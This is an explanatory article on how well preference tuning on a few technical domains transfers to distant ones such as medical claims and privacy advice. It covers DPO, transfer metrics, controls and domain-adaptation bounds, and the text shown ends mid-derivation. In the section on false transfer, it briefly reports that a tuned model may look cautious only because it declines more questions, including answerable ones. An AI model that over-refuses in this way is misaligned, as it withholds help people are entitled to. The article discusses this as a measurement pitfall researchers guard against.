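# Does preference tuning on a few narrow domains transfer to distant ones?

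## What preference tuning is and what counts as a near or far domain

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers. People or another model mark the better answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers then adjust the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more likely.

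No collection of preference pairs covers everything that users will later ask about. A company may gather pairs in the few subjects where it has experts, then release the tuned model to people who ask about their health or their landlord. The problem of transfer between domains is whether the tuning affects the model's answers in those other subjects, and whether it improves them.

Suppose a company collects 600 preference pairs, 200 each from code review, network operations and data analysis. In every pair, the chosen answer claims no more than the evidence in the prompt shows, and the rejected answer claims more. One code-review prompt asks whether a patch fixes a bug, and includes the patch and a test report in which three modules passed and two others were not tested. The chosen answer says that the bug is gone from the three tested modules and that the other two still need testing. The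 rejected answer just says yes. In a network prompt, connections begin to drop an hour after a router update. The chosen answer says the update may be the cause and names the log that would confirm this or rule it out, while the rejected answer says the update is the cause.

The company then tests the tuned model on three kinds of prompt that are not in the pairs. Some concern database administration, a fourth technical subject. Others present a short medical claim with the summary of a study, and the model must label the claim supported, contradicted or undecided. The rest ask for privacy advice, such as whether a parent should put a tracking app on a teenager's phone.

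### How the pairs change the model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure as it stood before their own method. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good example answers, without any comparisons. They next let this model produce two answers to each prompt and ask people which is better. From these marks they train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

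$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. In the last phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. The same limit affects transfer. In the invented example, the reward model would have seen only three technical subjects, so its score for a piece of privacy advice would be an extrapolation.

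Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning phase. They showed that a language model's own probabilities can do the work of the score, provided one measures them against a frozen copy of the model from before the tuning. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss on one pair is

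$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the frozen copy. The difference of their logarithms, or log-ratio, $h(y)$, measures how much the answer has gained or lost probability since tuning began. The constant $\beta$ comes from the penalty in the older procedure.

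Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the chosen answer in the code-review pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has one of −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the frozen copy, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin between them is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. This is down from log 2, or about 0.693, at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

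How strongly the pair still affects the model depends on a weight in the gradient, which is now σ(−0.5), or about 0.378. This weight and $\beta$ both scale an adjustment that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight started at 0.5. If the margin grew to 3, it would fall below 0.05 and the pair would hardly affect the model. A pair that the model still ranked in the wrong order would have a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

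The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also produce a margin of 0.5 and the same loss, although the chosen answer would then be less probable than before. More important for transfer, the formula has no term for the subject of the prompt or the reason behind the mark, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers can lower the loss. The 600 pairs fit the company's intended rule, "match the claim to the evidence", but they also fit "mention a check that nobody has run", "use cautious words" and, if the chosen answers happen to be longer, "write more". All these rules pick the same answers on the training prompts, so the company cannot tell from the marks which of them the model has learned. The model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update on a code-review question also changes its answers about medicine,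 in ways that theory can partly predict.

### Three axes of distance

"Domain" has no settled meaning among language researchers, which makes it hard to say how far medicine lies from code review. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), Plank called the term overloaded, because some researchers use it for vocabulary and others for genre, style or medium. Plank also noted that most work on adapting models to new domains assumes a source and a target without much attention to how they differ, and proposed picturing texts as points in a many-dimensional space and a collection of texts as a region of it. The survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) adopts this idea and recommends the word "variety" instead of "domain".

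People also disagree about which domain a text belongs to. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired twelve people to label English texts by genre and topic, with three people labelling each text. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. For genre, it was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages. For ten broad topics, it was about 0.52 at both lengths, and for a hundred finer topics it was 0.42 on sentences and 0.38 on passages. All three labellers classified one sentence from an interview, about great poetry born of failure, as textbook writing. Single sentences are a hard test, and a question about drug doses is easier to classify than a stray remark. Still, if careful readers agree only moderately on what a text is about, a label such as "medical" is a rough guide to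 how far a model's tuning has to transfer.

In preference tuning, the test can differ from the training pairs in three ways: the subject, the task format, and the standard by which one answer is better than another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a similar list, describing the shift between source and target as one of style, topic or implicit preference criteria.

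The standard deserves its own axis because changing it affects a model differently from changing the prompts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing and sorted the experiments by, among other things, the kind of shift involved. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for a given input stays the same. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the right output changes, and in a full shift both change. For preference pairs, a covariate shift means new prompts under the old standard, which a model that has learned the standard should handle. Under a label shift, the same model goes wrong because it learned the old standard and still prefers the kind of answer that used to be better.

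In a near shift, the subject changes but the task format and the standard for a good answer stay much the same. In a far shift, the format, the standard, or both change along with the subject. The company's three tests fit these definitions as follows.

| Test | Subject | Task format | Standard of a better answer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database administration | New, still technical | Same: a written answer to a technical question | Same: claim no more than the evidence shows | Near |
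| Medical claims | New | Changed: one of three verdicts | Largely the same, though medicine has its own rules about which studies count for more | Far |
| Privacy advice | New | Much the same: a written answer to a question | Changed: interests of different people conflict, and evidence alone does not decide between them | Far |

Medical claims and privacy advice both count as far domains, but a model could fail on them for unrelated reasons, so an average over the two tests would not describe its performance on either. If the 600 pairs taught the model to write careful paragraphs, it could not show that skill on the medical test, which asks only for a three-way verdict. The privacy test allows a careful paragraph, but care about evidence doesn't settle whether the parent's worry outweighs the teenager's claim to be left alone.

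Published experiments are not always easy to classify as near or far. Karouzos and colleagues train on questions from a forum for engineers and test on a forum for cooks, and they call this a near shift because the surface format is constant. They add that the "epistemic style" changes, which suggests that the standard for a good answer also shifts somewhat. Another of their tests moves from summarising informal Reddit posts to summarising news articles, so the task stays the same but the register becomes formal. Their safety test keeps the broad standard, a safe answer, and changes the kind of harm from cybercrime to violence. The names of the subjects are a poor measure of distance, since by name alone cooking might seem further from engineering than violence is from cybercrime.

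### Where "near" and "far" come from

The words "near" and "far" have a history in psychology, where researchers have studied for over a century whether practice at one task helps with another. *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* credits Perkins and Salomon with popularizing the terms "near transfer" and "far transfer". An example of near transfer is a mechanic repairing a new car built much like the old ones, and an example of far transfer is a chess player applying a principle of strategy away from the board.

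In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci proposed a taxonomy of transfer with nine dimensions. Three concern what a person carries over: the kind of skill learned, the kind of change in performance, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social situation, and the modality (such as speech or writing). They argued that the long dispute over whether far transfer happens had made little progress because researchers had not specified these dimensions and so were comparing "apples and oranges". They also thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

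That warning applies well to language models, because a transfer ratio (the gain in the target domain divided by the gain in the source domain) means little until we know which axes changed. According to *A Special Issue Introduction*, a review of cognitive psychology in education, psychologists take near transfer as evidence that a learner has retained something and far transfer as evidence of conceptual understanding. The second inference is weaker for language models. Cautious wording can appear in an answer on any subject, so an effect may reach a distant domain even if the model has learned no general principle.

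*Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a systematic review in psychology, found no official method for deciding whether a test measures near or far transfer, so it used general guidelines. Under these guidelines, if a game trains people to recall an item from a few steps earlier in a sequence, an ordinary version of that task measures near transfer and a test of overall memory measures far transfer.

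In machine learning, the terms "near" and "far" are also used in research on out-of-distribution detection, which develops methods for flagging inputs unlike the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022) is an image benchmark. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, its near sets are two other collections of object photographs, and its far sets contain textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. Other papers separate near from far differently. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a numerical cut-off on how readily a group of classifiers mistakes the outside images for familiar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses similarity of meaning and appearance for the small-photograph sets, but for ImageNet, a much more varied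 collection, it uses how hard the outside images are to detect.

Measuring the distance between datasets is better than relying on intuition, and it also shows that whether a dataset is "far" depends on which dataset it is compared with. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, grouped image sets by their distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. The images of house numbers were at a middle distance from the CIFAR photographs but far from another training set, TinyImageNet.

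*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) classifies text datasets as near or far by the type of document. The researchers trained a model to summarise BBC articles, and counted articles from other news publishers as near and forum posts and dialogues as far. Results from a detector that compared the model's internal representations of the inputs supported this division. On a scale where 0.5 means that two sets are indistinguishable and 1 means perfect separation, the detector scored 0.83 and 0.93 on the near sets and above 0.99 on all three far sets.

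Ren and colleagues also tested their translation model, which had learned from a standard English-French collection, on five other domains, including medicine and law. The same kind of detector scored 0.84 on the medical text but only 0.39 on the legal text, so it did not pick out the legal text as unfamiliar. The legal text shared more words with the training data than any other test set did, which makes law a near domain by that measure even though it sounds like a remote subject. Word overlap measures surface features, however, and would not reveal a change in the standard of a good answer.

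With large language models, it is also hard to say what lies outside the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this and uses a toy setting for a clean test, in which a model is trained from scratch on simple generated stories without typing errors and then given stories with errors added. Nobody can run an equivalent test for medicine on a commercial model, because its training data will include a great deal about medicine. In the invented example, medicine is missing only from the 600 pairs. Distance in preference tuning is therefore measured from the pairs to the test, and a subject can be far from the pairs even if the model's earlier training covered it thoroughly.

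Researchers thus have several ways to order domains but no agreed scale. The three axes do not provide one either, because they describe what changed but not how to compare, say, a large change of subject with a small change of standard.

### What might carry over

If the tuned model improves on medical claims, at least four things could have transferred from the technical pairs: knowledge, style, a trait, or a judgement about values. These mix in practice, but each would produce a different pattern of success and failure.

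Knowledge is the least likely of these to transfer, since a router log contains nothing about drug interactions. Tuning can, however, change which parts of the model's existing knowledge appear in its answers. Rafailov and colleagues make this distinction at the start of their paper with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to have information about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. If the company's model returns more correct medical verdicts after tuning, the most likely explanation is that it already contained the relevant facts and now uses them better.

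Style covers length, layout and phrasing. Caution can also be just a style, and it will then look like good judgement wherever the evidence is thin. A test can expose this by including claims for which the evidence is overwhelming. When asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, a model that has only learned cautious wording may reply that some studies point to a possible link, while a model that matches its claims to the evidence will say yes.

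Such matching would be a trait, a behavioural tendency that can appear in any subject. The company hopes for this rather than a subject habit, such as asking for the missing test run, which is useful in code review but has no counterpart in most questions about privacy. In the medical test, a model with the trait would answer "undecided" when a study had no comparison group and give a firm verdict when several large trials agreed. The database questions are less useful for telling trait from habit because they also involve missing logs and missing tests.

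A value judgement is about which interests matter more when they conflict. In the tracking-app case, the tuned model might carefully flag everything it does not know, including the local law and what the app's maker does with the location data, and still advise the parent without considering the teenager. A better privacy score would not prove that the model had considered the teenager, since the judge may be rewarding the cautious style.

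The pairs still contain value judgements. An engineer dealing with an outage may well prefer a probable cause now to a careful list of unknowns. By marking the careful answer as better every time, the company has put accuracy ahead of speed. If that priority transfers with the trait, the model will apply it to people who would have ranked the two differently.

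## How transfer between domains is measured

Four test scores are enough to describe transfer from one domain to another: the model's score in the source domain before and after tuning, $S_0$ and $S_1$, and its score in the target domain before and after tuning, $T_0$ and $T_1$. In preference tuning the score is often a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Researchers use the four scores to calculate several measures:

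- The target score is $T_1$.
- The target gain is $T_1 - T_0$, the improvement over the untuned model.
- The generalisation gap is $S_1 - T_1$.
- The transfer ratio is $(T_1 - T_0)/(S_1 - S_0)$, the target gain divided by the source gain.

These measures can disagree badly, as four invented tuning runs show.

| Run | Source score, before → after | Target score, before → after | Target gain | Gap after tuning | Transfer ratio |
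|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 70 | 68 → 69 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | 50 → 70 | 25 → 41 | 16 | 29 | 0.8 |
| C | 50 → 90 | 50 → 66 | 16 | 24 | 0.4 |
| D | 50 → 50.5 | 48 → 52 | 4 | −1.5 | 8 |

Tuning barely improved Run A in the target domain, where the model was already good, even though this run has the highest target score and a gap of only one point. Run B has the lowest target score and the largest gap, 29 points, but 25 of those points existed before tuning, and most of the source improvement carried over to the target domain. Runs B and C improved by the same amount in the target domain. C's ratio is half of B's only because tuning improved C more in the source domain, which does not make the model any worse in the target domain.

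The gap is easier to interpret when split into two parts:

$$S_1 - T_1 = (S_0 - T_0) + \big[(S_1 - S_0) - (T_1 - T_0)\big]$$

Only the part in square brackets, the source gain minus the target gain, comes from tuning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), which tracked a model during reinforcement learning on maths problems, reports this difference directly. After 100 training steps, accuracy had risen by 1.74 points on in-domain tasks and fallen by 0.31 points on others, a difference of about 2 points. The difference then widened and levelled off after about 600 steps, when the model had seen all the training data once. Two experiments can therefore disagree about transfer just because one stopped training earlier.

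Published results show the same disagreement between measures. Karouzos and colleagues tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries, using SFT followed by DPO, and tested it on news summaries. Before tuning, its win rates were 45.0% on Reddit and 16.0% on news, a gap of 29.0 points. Tuning added 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so the gap grew to 31.8 points and the transfer ratio was 0.94. When they used the same procedure to tune on engineering questions and test on cooking questions, the gap after tuning was only 2.1 points. But the ratio was 0.06, because the engineering win rate gained 9.4 points while the cooking win rate rose only from 61.4% to 62.0%. Transfer to cooking therefore looks much better than transfer to news when measured by the gap, but much worse when measured by the ratio.

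Win rates make the gap even harder to interpret, because each domain has its own reference answers. A model may win only 16% of the time on news because the reference summaries there are better than those on Reddit. Measured transfer also depends on which model counts as "untuned". Karouzos and colleagues started from a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and SFT on Reddit data raised its news win rate to 36.1% before any preference tuning. The SFT model is the better baseline for a question about preference tuning. Relative to that model, DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, which lowers the ratio of the news gain to the Reddit gain to 0.73.

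### Why the ratio fails when the source gain is small

In run D, tuning hardly changed the source score, so the ratio divides a modest target gain by a number close to zero. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the source score after tuning were 49.5 on a second test instead of 50.5, the ratio would change from 8 to −8, and at exactly 50 it would be undefined.

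A transfer ratio can also be high when performance falls in both domains. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 817 worked maths problems and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. Its performance fell by 2.89% in maths and by 9.8% in engineering. Dividing the engineering change by the maths change gives a transfer ratio of 3.4.

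In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a related ratio that has the same small-denominator problem. They trained reward models in a "weak-to-strong" arrangement, in which a small model learns from a dataset's own preference labels and then labels more pairs, and a larger model learns from those new labels. The ratio divides the larger model's gain over the small one by the gain it would have made if trained on the dataset's own labels. In one case, a gain of 0.82 points became a ratio of roughly 1,000%, which implies a denominator of less than a tenth of a point.

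Le and colleagues reported the ratio for comparison with earlier work, along with the source gain, the target gain, and a net score that subtracts any source loss from the target gain. One training method gained 9.95 points on an unfamiliar dataset but lost 15.67 on its source, for a net score of −5.72. The target gain alone would have made that method look successful. The safest practice is to report both gains with their uncertainty, and the ratio is useful only when the source gain is far from zero.

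### Test layouts and their controls

The smallest experiment has one source domain and one target domain. It needs the untuned model as a baseline and two further controls. The first is a copy of the model tuned on other data with equal compute. The company with 600 technical pairs could tune a second copy on 600 pairs about spelling and tone, with answers of similar length and the same number of training steps. If that copy improved just as much on medical claims, the gain would not be specific to the technical pairs. The second control is a copy tuned on pairs from the target domain, which serves as a ceiling. A gain of 3 points on medical claims indicates much stronger transfer if tuning on medical pairs would have gained 4 points than if it would have gained 20.

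A control can also separate the subject of the training data from its quality. Karouzos and colleagues found that training on synthetic preference pairs from the target domain, news, greatly improved news summaries. A larger model had written the answers marked as chosen, so its skill might have explained the gain. To test this, they used the same model to make synthetic pairs for Reddit. After SFT and DPO, the news win rate was 58.1% with the original Reddit data, 62.9% with synthetic Reddit data and 78.5% with synthetic news data. Using the larger model's answers therefore added 4.8 points, and changing the subject from Reddit to news added another 15.6.

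Testing a single pair of domains cannot show whether transfer is weak because the domains are far apart or because the target domain is hard to improve. Tuning on preference pairs from the target domain helps to distinguish these causes, as does swapping the source and target, but Karouzos and colleagues test transfer in only one direction.

With three or more domains, researchers can leave out each in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with three areas of biology. They trained models on known outcomes, not preference pairs, to read experimental results and state the probability that a hypothesis is true. They compared each model with one trained on all three areas and calculated "retention", the fraction of the full model's performance that remained.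 Retention was 70.0% when the missing area was the effect of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, but 26.3% when it was links between genetic variants and human traits.

Igoe and colleagues then split the score into calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the hypotheses turn out true, and the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones. Only calibration carried over to the missing area. For the company, the equivalent would be a model that is about as cautious as it should be across medical claims overall, but cannot distinguish the claims that need caution from those that don't.

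When researchers leave one domain out of training, they need to compare the resulting model with two others on that domain. The untuned model serves as a floor, and a model trained on all the domains serves as a ceiling. Researchers also need to control for the amount of training data, because a model trained on two of three equally sized domains has seen a third fewer examples. They can either add examples from the remaining domains or shrink the full model's training set to match. This design measures the combined effect of the remaining domains but doesn't show which of them helped.

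Researchers can show that with a full matrix, by training one model on each domain and testing every model on every domain. For the company's three technical subjects plus medicine and privacy, this would take 5 training runs and 25 tests. The diagonal, where source and target are the same, gives a ceiling for each target. An extra row for the untuned model gives the baselines, and another for a model tuned on unrelated data gives the equal-compute control.

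*Donors and Recipients* (2025) applies this layout to tasks and languages. Each cell is the change in percentage points from the untuned model, and the paper also reports the share of targets that improved. Averaging over a source's targets gives a "donor" score, and averaging over a target's sources gives a "recipient" score. Recipient scores are useful because if a target improves after training on any source, its improvement is weak evidence that a particular source transfers well.

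A matrix can also separate the effect of changing the domain from the effect of changing the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained three models on each of twelve datasets of harmful or otherwise bad examples, which varied in both task and domain, and tested every trained model on all twelve. The bad behaviour carried over substantially when only the domain changed, and dropped more sharply when the task changed. If the same holds for good behaviour, the three-way verdict in the company's medical test is a bigger concern than the medical subject matter. The 144 results for each model are not independent, because each dataset affects a whole row and a whole column, so the number of domains limits precision more than the number of cells does.

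Le and colleagues' results show why ceilings matter in a matrix. On unfamiliar datasets, larger models trained with the ordinary weak-to-strong method fell 6.37 points short of the ceiling on average. Le and colleagues attributed only 1.15 points of this gap to the small teacher's labels. The other 5.2 points remained even when the larger model learned from the source dataset's own labels, so better labels of the same pairs would not have removed them. The datasets differed in prompts, answer styles and annotation rules, so the experiment could not establish which difference caused the remaining gap.

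### When apparent transfer is false

Even with the right controls, a target score can rise for reasons other than transfer. The most familiar reason is length. If the model has only learned to write more, a judge who likes detail will prefer its answers on every subject. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers of similar length, or by training on pairs whose chosen answers are no longer than the rejected ones.

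A model that seems to have learned caution may just be refusing more often. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, used SFT to teach a small model to decline questions whose answers nobody can know in advance. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, and the tests covered cryptocurrency prices, sports fixtures and the weather. On a test set with 216 unknowable questions and 72 answerable ones, a model that declined everything would have scored 50 on Aggarwal's truthfulness measure, above the 42 that Aggarwal had set in advance as the score to beat. To correct for this, Aggarwal asked answerable questions about the same data and subtracted the share of these the model declined from the share of unknowable questions it declined. A model that declines everything scores zero on this measure. The medical test uses claims with overwhelming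 evidence for the same purpose.

Changes in output format can look like changes in judgement. Suppose the company's untuned model answers a medical question with "The study supports this", but the scoring program accepts only the word "supported". If tuning makes the model reply with the bare label, its score will rise even if it reads studies no better than before. Aggarwal scored every answer with a strict program and a lenient one that accepted equivalent labels, and in some conditions the results differed by 100 percentage points. Any comparison should use both kinds of scoring on the tuned and untuned models.

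The answer format can also affect the behaviour being measured. Aggarwal's trained model reliably declined unknowable questions only when the format left room for reasoning. In one run of a variant training recipe, the model gave a probability for all 48 unknowable questions under a restrictive format. A test in a single format could therefore have shown either complete transfer or none, depending on the format.

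Shared wording is harder to spot. In Aggarwal's three new domains, the word "will" appeared in every unknowable question and in none of the answerable ones, so a model could have scored perfectly by declining any question that contained it. Aggarwal built another set whose answerable questions were also about the future and used "will", and the trained model still told the two kinds apart. This makes it unlikely that the model relied on the word, but the three original domains still have the flaw, and Aggarwal calls it the main open threat to the study's validity.

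*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect specious claims about research methods in one field, then tested it on another. To check for shared wording, the study measured vocabulary overlap and found that the specious texts from any two fields shared at most 17.1% of their combined vocabulary. The specious texts were also shorter than the plausible ones, which rules out a simple preference for length. Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared verbal cue, though, since a single word was enough to separate Aggarwal's questions. Removing or rewriting the suspect template and testing again is a more direct check.

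Test prompts can also share a format with the training pairs, such as a scenario followed by a fixed list of options. The tuned model may then behave well only on prompts in that format, and act as it did before tuning in ordinary conversation. Researchers can check for this by rewriting the test items as everyday messages or by using prompts from real users.

The last problem is that the judge may not apply the norms of the subject. Karouzos and colleagues compared their judge, a language model, with three human annotators on 60 questions from each forum. The judge agreed with people 62–80% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. This suggests that the judge was about as reliable as a person on general helpfulness, but it does not establish that the judge applied the subject's norms. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed a judge to penalise engineering-style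 answers about cooking, models tuned only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points. Researchers can check for this problem by having people who know the subject score a sample, or at least by using a judge whose instructions include the subject's standards.

### Putting a number on the distance between domains

If the distance between domains reliably predicted transfer, developers could estimate how well tuning would work in a new domain before running the experiment. One way to measure distance is to train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart the domains are. Another is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its content, and measure how far apart the two groups of embeddings are.

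Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words). An untuned model's perplexity on medical text reflects its earlier training, not how far that text is from the company's 600 pairs. One could better estimate that distance by training a copy of the model on the technical text alone and measuring how much its perplexity on medical text changes.

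These measures do not always agree. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) expected that the more specialised text differs from ordinary web text, the more a model benefits from seeing it early in training instead of only at the end. In a controlled experiment that varied the amount of Japanese in a translation model's early training, all five of their distance measures correlated with this benefit at above 0.85 in absolute value. But across three real specialities (music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs), measures based on word sequences correlated with the benefit at only 0.32 to 0.57. The classifier's correlation went from +0.90 to −0.98, because it placed music closest to web text although music benefited most.

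A correlation across three domains is very fragile, and the classifier separated even music from web text almost perfectly, so its ranking rested on tiny differences. Still, a measure that works when only one factor varies can evidently fail across different kinds of domain. Only the model's prediction error on each domain after fine-tuning on it ranked the three correctly. Developers cannot use that error as a quick forecast, because they would have to train on the target domain first.

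Studies of transfer between languages cover many more pairs. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) ran 816 experiments with 12 African languages and three models. Their better embedding measures had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with transfer, while another popular measure had a correlation of only about 0.1. When they pooled the results of different models, some correlations changed sign. A distance measure that appears to predict transfer in pooled results may therefore have the opposite correlation in the model a developer is using.

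A source can also look close to every target because models learn the task well from it. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) examined 72 language pairs on the task of labelling each sentence of a paper by its role. Performance in the source language correlated with performance in the target language, at between 0.49 and 0.86 depending on the model. When the study controlled for source performance, similarity in the structure of the papers still helped predict transfer for some models, but the relatedness of the languages did not help for any of them.

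Zhang and colleagues tried to predict transfer from a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes that activity as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. They placed worked maths answers in the prompt and identified the 100 features that changed most. To score another subject, they measured how strongly worked examples from that subject changed the same features. These scores correlated at above 0.7 with the size of the change that SFT on maths later caused. Raw internal activity did not predict the change.

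The method predicts the size of a change but not its direction, which was acceptable for Zhang and colleagues because performance fell in nearly every subject. They tested it only on the subjects that had changed most and least, which tends to inflate a correlation. With reinforcement learning the correlation was low, because the worked answers no longer identified the features that training would change. Preference tuning also has no single correct answer to place in the prompt, so the method may have the same difficulty.

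None of these four studies used preference pairs. With pairs, distances calculated from the prompts don't reflect which response was preferred. If the company swapped the marks on all 600 pairs, the model would learn to claim more than the evidence shows, and any effect on medical answers would probably reverse, but those distances would stay the same.

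## What theory predicts for subjects outside the training data

Distances calculated from prompts alone ignore the preference labels, so a theory of transfer needs a quantity that depends on both prompts and labels. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved an upper bound on the error that a classifier trained in one domain can have in another. A preference-tuned model fits their setting if its task is to choose the better of two answers and its error is the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order. This error doesn't measure how well the model writes its own answers.

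For a model $h$ trained on a source domain $S$ and tested on a target domain $T$, the limit is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Suppose the company with 600 technical pairs tests its model on medical pairs, each with a right and a wrong verdict on a claim.

- The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of new technical pairs that the model misranks, say 5%.
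- The divergence $d(S,T)$ depends on the rules the model could have learned. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on technical pairs with how often they disagree on medical pairs. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any two rules produce. "Match the claim to the evidence" and "use cautious words" never disagree on the technical pairs. If they disagree on 40% of the medical pairs, because the evidence for many medical claims is overwhelming, half the divergence is at least 0.40.
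- The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule can reach. If the best rule misranks 2% of technical pairs and 4% of medical pairs, $\lambda$ is 0.06.

Even if no two rules differ by more than 0.40, the limit is 0.51, slightly above the 0.50 share of pairs that a coin toss would misrank.

The formula follows from adding three inequalities. The tuned model's target error is at most the best joint rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

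Privacy advice has a different standard for a good answer than technical advice does. If the model could learn only simple rules, none would do well in both domains, so the joint error would be large. A flexible model could learn a rule that applies one standard to questions about routers and another to questions about teenagers, which would make the joint error small. But it could also learn a rule that applies the technical standard everywhere. These two rules agree on every technical pair and disagree on privacy, so the divergence would be large instead. In both cases, the 600 pairs contain no information about which standard to apply to privacy.

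### Why the bound cannot forecast a result

The divergence is a worst case over all the rules a model could learn, although training finds only one. A large neural network can fit almost any rule, so two of the rules it could learn will agree on all the technical pairs and disagree on nearly all the medical ones. Half the divergence is then close to 1, and the limit would hold even if every answer were wrong.

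Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and 600 prompts from each domain, this term is about 25 at 95% confidence, while the largest possible error is 1. The joint error is also a problem, because measuring it requires labeled pairs from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier.

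They tested the ideas behind the bound on Amazon product reviews, with a classifier that labels each review positive or negative. With clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance to books or DVDs was above one half, and they caution that their curves are not numerical proxies for the true error. More distant sources did lead to higher target error, so the distances were more useful for ranking sources. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and still found all of them vacuous, meaning too loose to rule out any error rate. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for limited samples. Combining the bounds with a newer, data-dependent analysis improved them greatly.

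The bound explains why adding source data can stop helping. More technical pairs can lower the source error, but they do not change the divergence or the joint error. Using values close to those of their review data, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that someone with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples should ignore even an unlimited supply of source data.

### How one pair changes the answer to another

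The bound treats the model as a black box. Following a single training step gives a more detailed prediction. Let $m_i$ be the margin of training pair $i$, so that the DPO loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(m_i)$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is $-\sigma(-m_i)\nabla m_i$, where $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the average loss over $N$ pairs therefore changes the parameters by

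$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i$$

Now take a pair $j$ that is not in the training data. If the step is small, its margin changes by approximately $\nabla m_j \cdot \Delta\theta$, which gives

$$\Delta m_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\,\big(\nabla m_i \cdot \nabla m_j\big)$$

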